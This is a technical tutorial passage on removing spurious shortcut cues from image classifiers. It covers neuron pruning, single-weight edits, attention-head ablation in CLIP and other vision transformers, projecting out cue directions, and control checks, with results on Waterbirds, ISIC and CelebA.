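If worst-group accuracy stays low after last-layer retraining, comparing the new layer's accuracy on the balanced data with its accuracy on new examples can help identify the cause. High accuracy on the balanced data but low accuracy on new examples suggests overfitting, which more held-out data or a stronger penalty may reduce. Low accuracy on both, even with a weak penalty, suggests that the representation lacks a usable core feature. This can happen when the cue matched every training label, as with the vehicles in the Dominoes images. In that case, a different pretrained model or fine-tuning on balanced data is more promising than retraining the last layer again.

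Worst-group accuracy can rise even when the model relies on the shortcut cue as much as before. If accuracy rises in every group of one class and falls in every group of the other, the model may just have become more likely to predict the first class. Comparing accuracy with and without the cue within each class helps to distinguish this from a change in reliance on the cue. If the developer created the missing group by editing images, the test should include similar edits in the other class.

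If worst-group accuracy hardly changes while the classifier shifts toward lower-variance directions, whitening has probably missed the cue. Whitening can also amplify noise when there are about as many examples as features. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with a covariance estimate that limits how much low-variance directions are rescaled.

It is easy to miss that fine-tuning has failed to remove a shortcut, because accuracy on images without the cue can look normal. The clearest test is to put the cue back into the images, paired at random with the labels. A large drop in accuracy means the network still uses the cue. Adding such images to the fine-tuning data is then a better next step than training for longer on images without the cue.

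## Correcting a model by removing neurons, attention heads or directions

Last-layer retraining leaves the spurious cue in the representation, and a fine-tuned model may still use it. Another approach is to find and switch off the part of the trained network that carries the cue. These edits take little computation, and most leave the rest of the network unchanged. However, they require knowing what the cue is and finding where the network represents it.

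Researchers have tried three kinds of edit:

- **Neurons and weights.** Measure how strongly each neuron responds to the cue, then set the weights leading out of the most responsive neurons to zero. This requires images in which someone has outlined the cue.
- **Attention heads.** Each self-attention step in a transformer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Find the heads whose output describes the cue, then replace their output with its average over many images. This is called mean ablation. An ablated head adds the same numbers for every image, so it no longer carries information about any particular one.
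- **Directions.** Treat the representation as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Find the direction in which the point moves when the cue appears, then remove the differences between images along that direction. This requires examples with and without the cue.

CNNs and vision transformers both have neurons, weights and directions that can be edited, but only transformers have attention heads. A hybrid such as MaxViT has heads only in its attention layers.

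### Switching off neurons

Le and colleagues looked for neurons devoted to the cue with GradCAM, a method that makes a heatmap of the image regions that most affect a given value in the network. For each neuron feeding the final layer, they kept only the strongest part of the heatmap and measured how much of it lay on the cue. The neuron's spurious score is the average over $N$ images:

$$s_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|B_{ij}\cap M_j|}{|B_{ij}|},$$

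where $B_{ij}$ is the set of pixels highlighted for neuron $i$ in image $j$, and $M_j$ is the set of pixels that show the cue. A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the highlighted area lies on the cue.

In a ResNet-18 trained on the ISIC skin-lesion photographs, neurons' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. The highest-scoring neurons consistently highlighted the coloured patch, and the lowest-scoring ones highlighted the lesion. Neurons in the middle of the range highlighted the patch in some images and the lesion in others.

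The table shows the results after Le and colleagues disconnected every neuron with a score above 0.7. The last column gives the drop in detection caused by a patch.

| ResNet-18 | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| High-scoring neurons removed | 59% | 40% | 19 |
| Final layer fine-tuned on balanced data | 75% | 51% | 24 |
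| High-scoring neurons removed, then final layer fine-tuned | 77% | 56% | 21 |

Removing the neurons raised worst-group accuracy by 3 points, but detection without a patch also rose by 2 points, so the network relied on the patch almost as much as before. The neurons in the middle of the range, which also respond to the patch, were still connected.

Learned pruning worked much better. Le and colleagues used PruSC, which learns which weights to delete and leaves the others unchanged. It removed 48% of the network and raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 73%, close to the result of last-layer retraining. Pruning also lowered the average spurious score of the neurons still in use from 0.40 to 0.18, while retraining left it at 0.39.

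In a related experiment, they learned which weights to keep from training data that excluded benign images with patches. The resulting network detected 49% of malignant lesions without a patch and 45% of those with one. The patch now had little effect on detection, but the network caught fewer patch-free cancers than the original did. Some of the deleted weights must therefore have helped it recognise malignant lesions as well as patches.

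### Whether heatmaps are fair to vision transformers

Le and colleagues found no clear set of cue neurons in ViT-B/16. Its average spurious score was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 for ResNet-18. The published distribution of ViT-B/16 scores runs from about 0.1 to 0.4, so a threshold of 0.7 would remove no neurons. They conclude that transformers mix spurious and core features more than CNNs do.

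The scores may partly reflect the heatmap method, GradCAM, which assumes that a value at one position in a late layer describes the same position in the image. This is reasonable for a CNN, whose receptive fields stay centred on the same spot, but self-attention can move information about a coloured patch to any other position. The heatmap could then highlight where the network stores the information instead of where it came from.

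Diffuse heatmaps also affect the score directly. If a heatmap covers an image evenly, its score equals the share of the image that the cue covers, which is small for a calibration patch. This could explain the low scores on ISIC, but not the score of 0.14 on Waterbirds, where the cue is the background and usually fills much of the image. Many of the Waterbirds heatmaps may have been empty, since a neuron that highlights nothing counts as zero.

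Some independent evidence suggests that GradCAM is inaccurate on transformers. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* compared heatmaps with the outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs. For DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, GradCAM matched the outlines less well than a method that adds up each patch's contribution to the representation. The difference was largest for MaxViT. The comparison included no pure CNN, so it doesn't show that GradCAM is less accurate on transformers than on CNNs.

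Le and colleagues also found that, in one layer of the ViT, four of the twelve heads attended strongly to the coloured patch while updating the representation of a part of the image that showed the lesion. This is consistent with mixing, but it comes from a single example, and strong attention doesn't prove that the information affects the diagnosis.

The low scores therefore show that this method can't find cue neurons in the transformer, but the transformer may still have some. Le and colleagues tested learned pruning only on the ResNet-18, so the scores also don't show whether transformers are harder to prune.

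### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change only one weight per class in the final layer. Their method works as follows:

1. Copy the network and replace its final layer with one that predicts the cue, such as land or water. Train only this new layer.
2. Score each weight in the new layer by how strongly it is involved in recognising the cue. The score combines the size of the activations and gradients with how specific they are to particular classes.
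3. Find the corresponding weight in the original network and change it.

If $w$ is the list of weights for a class and $w_j$ is the selected weight, its new value is

$$w_j'=-r\,\frac{\|w\|^2-w_j^2+1}{w_j}+(1-r)\,w_j,$$

where $r$ sets the strength of the edit between 0 and 1. At full strength, the new decision boundary is at right angles to the old one.

Suppose $\|w\|^2=1$ and $w_j=0.5$. A full edit changes the weight to −3.5, so the neuron has seven times as much influence as before, in the opposite direction. With $r=0.13$, the weight becomes −0.02, which almost removes the neuron's influence. A negative weight can cancel some of the cue's influence through other neurons, which may be why changing one weight can achieve more than disconnecting a group of neurons.

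| Model and dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 89.3% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% |
| ViT-B/16, CelebA | 94.1% | 95.4% |

On Waterbirds, the edit removed 72% of the ResNet's worst-group error and 40% of the transformer's. Both models ended at about the same worst-group accuracy because the transformer started with less error. The transformer's average accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The CelebA results aren't comparable because the ResNet's task was to recognise blond hair, while Hakemi and colleagues took their transformers from Ghosal and colleagues, who used grey hair as the label.

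The method needs information about the cue, although Hakemi and colleagues describe it as needing no group annotations. They used gender labels for 202,599 photographs to train the cue classifier for CelebA. They also chose $r$ by checking how the edit changed average and worst-group accuracy, which requires some examples with group labels.

The method works less well when the cue shares features with something else. Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to separate odd from even handwritten digits, then tried to make it forget one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, possibly because an 8 contains all the features of a 3.

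### Removing attention heads from CLIP

Heads are convenient to edit because the final representation of a vision transformer is a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write it, leaving aside normalisation, as

$$z=P\Big(z_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}a_{l,h}+\sum_{l}m_l\Big),$$

where $z_0$ is the initial class token, $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to it, $m_l$ is what the fully connected network in layer $l$ adds, and $P$ is a matrix that maps the result into the space CLIP shares with text. Removing a head deletes one term of the sum. The head's output also affects later layers, but this method leaves those indirect effects in place.

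Few of the terms matter much. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced every $m_l$ with its average, the ImageNet accuracy of three CLIP models fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Almost all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total in CLIP ViT-L/14.

To find out what each head does, Gandelsman and colleagues compared its output with the CLIP vectors of 3,498 short image descriptions and selected the descriptions that accounted for most of the output's variation between images. Some heads clearly specialised in something, such as colours, counting or shapes, while others had no obvious theme. The researchers used the descriptions to identify by hand the heads concerned with locations, then ablated them. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. The table shows worst-group accuracy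 on Waterbirds.

| CLIP model | Location heads removed | Best of five random sets | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

For ViT-L/14, removing the location heads raised accuracy by 25 points, compared with 10 points for the best of five random sets of heads. For ViT-B/16, removing the best random set produced more than half the gain from removing the location heads. Choosing the best of five sets favours the control, but the result still shows that an increase in worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the right heads were removed.

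Worst-group accuracy understates the effect of the edit on ViT-H/14. Before the edit, the model was 33 points more accurate on waterbirds shown on water than on land, and the edit reduced this difference to 19 points. For landbirds, the difference between the two backgrounds fell from 25 points to 10. Worst-group accuracy stayed low mainly because the model often labeled waterbirds as landbirds, even on water.

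### The same edit on six pretrained models

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends this method to transformers with no text encoder. It splits a model's representation into the contributions of its heads and fully connected networks, then learns a linear map from each contribution into CLIP's space. Training keeps the maps close to rotations, so that features prominent in a component remain prominent after mapping.

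The study then scored each component for a feature such as "location", based on how closely that component's contribution varies with the whole representation along the directions for words like "forest" and "beach". For every model, it ablated the ten components that scored high for location and comparatively low for birds. It tested the models on a new version of Waterbirds whose backgrounds contain no stray birds. The last two columns of the table show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the groups whose background matches the bird.

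| Model | Worst group before | Worst group after | Share of error removed | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% | 56% | −4.1 | −2.6 |
| CLIP | 50.7% | 74.4% | 48% | −10.6 | −9.1 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 33% | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% | 31% | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% | 22% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% | 17% | −1.7 | −0.9 |

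The share of error removed is the fall in worst-group error divided by the original error. For CLIP, the error fell from 49.3% to 25.6%, so the share removed is 23.7/49.3, or 48%.

CLIP lost the most accuracy on the matching groups, but it had also depended on the background the most. The edit reduced the gap in its waterbird accuracy between the two backgrounds from 41 points to 7.

DINO, CLIP and DeiT all use the ViT-B/16 architecture, but the edit removed between 31% and 56% of their error, depending on the model. DINO and DeiT were also trained on the same ImageNet images, DINO without labels and DeiT with them. Pretraining therefore affects how well the edit works.

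The low figures for Swin and MaxViT are harder to interpret because the study removed a smaller share of their components. It separated each plain transformer into 65 components, so removing ten took out 15%, compared with 7% of Swin's 134 and 6% of MaxViT's 156. Swin lost no accuracy on the matching groups, which suggests that the study could have removed more. Single components in both models also responded only weakly to any one feature, and the study did not separate MaxViT's convolutional blocks into smaller components. The architecture may make these models harder to edit, but a fair test would remove a similar share of each model's components or continue until each model had lost the same amount of accuracy on the matching groups.

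Redundancy between layers could also affect how well the edit works. In the study, removing the last few layers left models trained on ImageNet with much of their accuracy, but CLIP and DINOv2 quickly lost all of theirs. If several layers carry the same information about the background, removing ten components leaves copies behind. But DINO was also trained on ImageNet, and the edit worked best on it, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation. The comparison also has no control in which random components are removed.

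### Removing part of a head

A head can carry useful information along with the cue. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, therefore divide each head into smaller parts. The matrix $W$ that determines what a head adds to the representation is a sum

$$W=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top,$$

in which each term detects information along the direction $u_k$ and writes it along the direction $v_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. This is called a singular value decomposition. Setting one $\sigma_k$ to zero removes one term and leaves the rest of the head intact.

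Each head in CLIP ViT-L/14 has 64 terms. Gentile and colleagues described each term with a few related concepts, such as "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", from a large dictionary. A language model then judged which terms concerned backgrounds. The method uses only CLIP's weights, so it needs no images.

On Waterbirds, removing the background terms raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random terms lowered it to 45.1%, which is good evidence that the choice of terms mattered. Removing whole location heads by setting their output to zero gave 68.0%, slightly less than removing the background terms. Gandelsman and colleagues instead replaced the heads' output with averages and reached 72.9% on the same kind of model. Removing terms is therefore not clearly more accurate than removing heads, but it doesn't require images to compute averages.

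Gentile and colleagues also compared attention heads before and after fine-tuning on flowers, pets and birds, and found that the directions $v_k$ hardly changed. If this holds for other tasks, a map of background terms made for the pretrained model could still be useful after fine-tuning.

### Projecting out a direction

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, describe a method that works on any network with an internal representation. If $a$ is the representation of an image in some layer, $v$ is a direction of length 1 that stands for the cue, and $\bar a$ is the average representation of images without the cue, the corrected representation is

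$$h(a)=a-v\,v^\top(a-\bar a).$$

The product $v^\top a$ is the image's position along the cue direction. If an image with the cue is at 5 and images without it average 1, the formula moves that image to 1. It also moves every other image to 1, so later layers can't use this direction to distinguish images.

The method assumes that adding the cue to an image moves the image's representation along $v$. It also assumes that all other features are orthogonal to $v$, so removing the cue leaves them unchanged.

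Bareeva and colleagues tested the first assumption on ResNet-18 by adding a cue to images and measuring how the representation moved. The cues were a green box in computer-generated pictures of birds and a light reflection in skin-lesion photographs. The table shows how well four estimates of $v$ aligned with the actual change, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Estimate of the cue direction | Green box | Reflection |
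|---|---|---|
| Pattern of change, from image pairs with and without the cue | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Pattern of change, from existing images | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Weights of a linear classifier, from image pairs | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Weights of a linear classifier, from existing images | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Projecting out an estimated direction reduces the cue's effect along its true direction by the square of the alignment between the two. An alignment of 0.82 removes about two-thirds of the effect, and an alignment of 0.10 removes about 1%. A linear classifier can detect a cue accurately and still give a poor direction to remove, because its weights point in whichever direction best separates images with the cue from images without it, and that may not be the cue's true direction.

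The second assumption also often fails. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises horses by the hurdles they jump over. Hurdles have stripes, so the hurdle direction overlaps with the stripe direction, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing the hurdle direction also removes 36% of the stripe signal. The formula applies to every image, so it weakens the stripe signal even in images of zebras without hurdles.

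One solution is to apply the correction only when it is needed. One version corrects an image only if the network first predicts a class associated with the cue, such as "horse". Another corrects an image only if a separate detector finds the cue, so any cue that the detector misses still influences the prediction. Both versions must run part of the network a second time for each image they correct.

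Bareeva and colleagues trained three CNNs (VGG16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0) on the generated birds and the lesion photographs. They report that conditional correction reduced the harm to useful features while keeping reliance on the cue low.

### Directions and heads compared on CLIP

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, tested direction-based methods on vision transformers. Ortho-Cali removes cue directions from the text vectors that CLIP uses as class labels, and Roboshot removes them from the image vector and strengthens directions that distinguish the classes. Yeo and colleagues compared both with removing the location heads and with a method of their own, which finds heads through the model's mistakes:

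1. Take images in which the background doesn't match the bird, and separate those the model gets wrong from those it gets right.
2. For each image, find the head that contributes most to the difference between the scores of the two classes.
3. Ablate the heads that stand out more often in the wrong predictions, since they probably carry the cue.
4. In the heads that stand out more often in the correct predictions, strengthen the directions that distinguish the classes.

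The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and accuracy on the hard backgrounds of CounterAnimal, the set of animal photographs described earlier. For CounterAnimal, the new method ablated the heads identified on Waterbirds.

| Edit | Waterbirds: B/16 | L/14 | H/14 | CounterAnimal: B/16 | L/14 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% | 54.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| Heads chosen by description | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
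| Text directions (Ortho-Cali) | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% | 52.9% | 60.0% | 70.4% |
| Image directions (Roboshot) | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.1% |
| Heads chosen from mistakes | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 66.3% | 73.8% |

Removing directions can work on transformers, but the results were less consistent than those from removing attention heads. Ortho-Cali raised worst-group accuracy by 29 points on ViT-L/14 but lowered it by 32 points on ViT-H/14.

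The new method was the most accurate on all three models, partly because it also strengthens useful features, which helped more than ablation alone. Unlike the others, it also uses background labels for the validation images. When CLIP predicted the backgrounds instead, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 61.8%, 75.5% and 73.7%, so the missing labels mattered only for the smallest model.

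Attention heads can also carry cues that don't occupy a separate part of the image, such as a person's gender. Yeo and colleagues tested whether CLIP recognised occupations equally well in generated pictures of men and women. For the ten occupations with the largest gaps between men and women, ViT-B/16 had an average gap of 74 points. Correcting heads chosen by description reduced it to 42 points, and correcting heads chosen from the model's mistakes reduced it to 10.

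An edit can also be combined with retraining. When Yeo and colleagues trained a small classifier on ViT-B/16 with a method that gives more weight to misclassified examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.3%. Adding their edit raised it to 86.4%.

### Checks that show an edit has failed

The most informative control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen parts several times, then compare the average and spread of those results with the result of the planned edit. If random removal helps nearly as much, the method has not located the cue, even if worst-group accuracy went up.

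An edit can also be too strong. Hakemi and colleagues increased the strength of their single-weight edit on a dataset of cats and dogs in which the objects around the animals predicted the label. At first, accuracy rose for both animals. Beyond a certain strength, cats replaced dogs as the worst group, and still stronger edits ruined the model. Plotting every group's accuracy against the strength of the edit or the number of parts removed can reveal this problem. If the worst group changes, the edit is probably too strong. The final test should use images that were not used to choose the strength.

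Testing an edit on a second dataset with the same kind of cue can show whether its benefit is specific to the first. In the comparison by Yeo and colleagues, removing CLIP's location heads raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8 to 17 points but lowered accuracy on CounterAnimal by 1 to 4 points.

The tests should also include classes for which the removed feature is legitimate, such as zebras after an edit that targets striped hurdles. If accuracy on these classes falls, the options are to estimate the direction from better image pairs, remove less, or apply the correction only when the cue is present. If a larger edit starts to damage these classes while the cue still affects predictions, the network probably represents the cue and the legitimate feature together, and retraining on balanced data is better than removing more.
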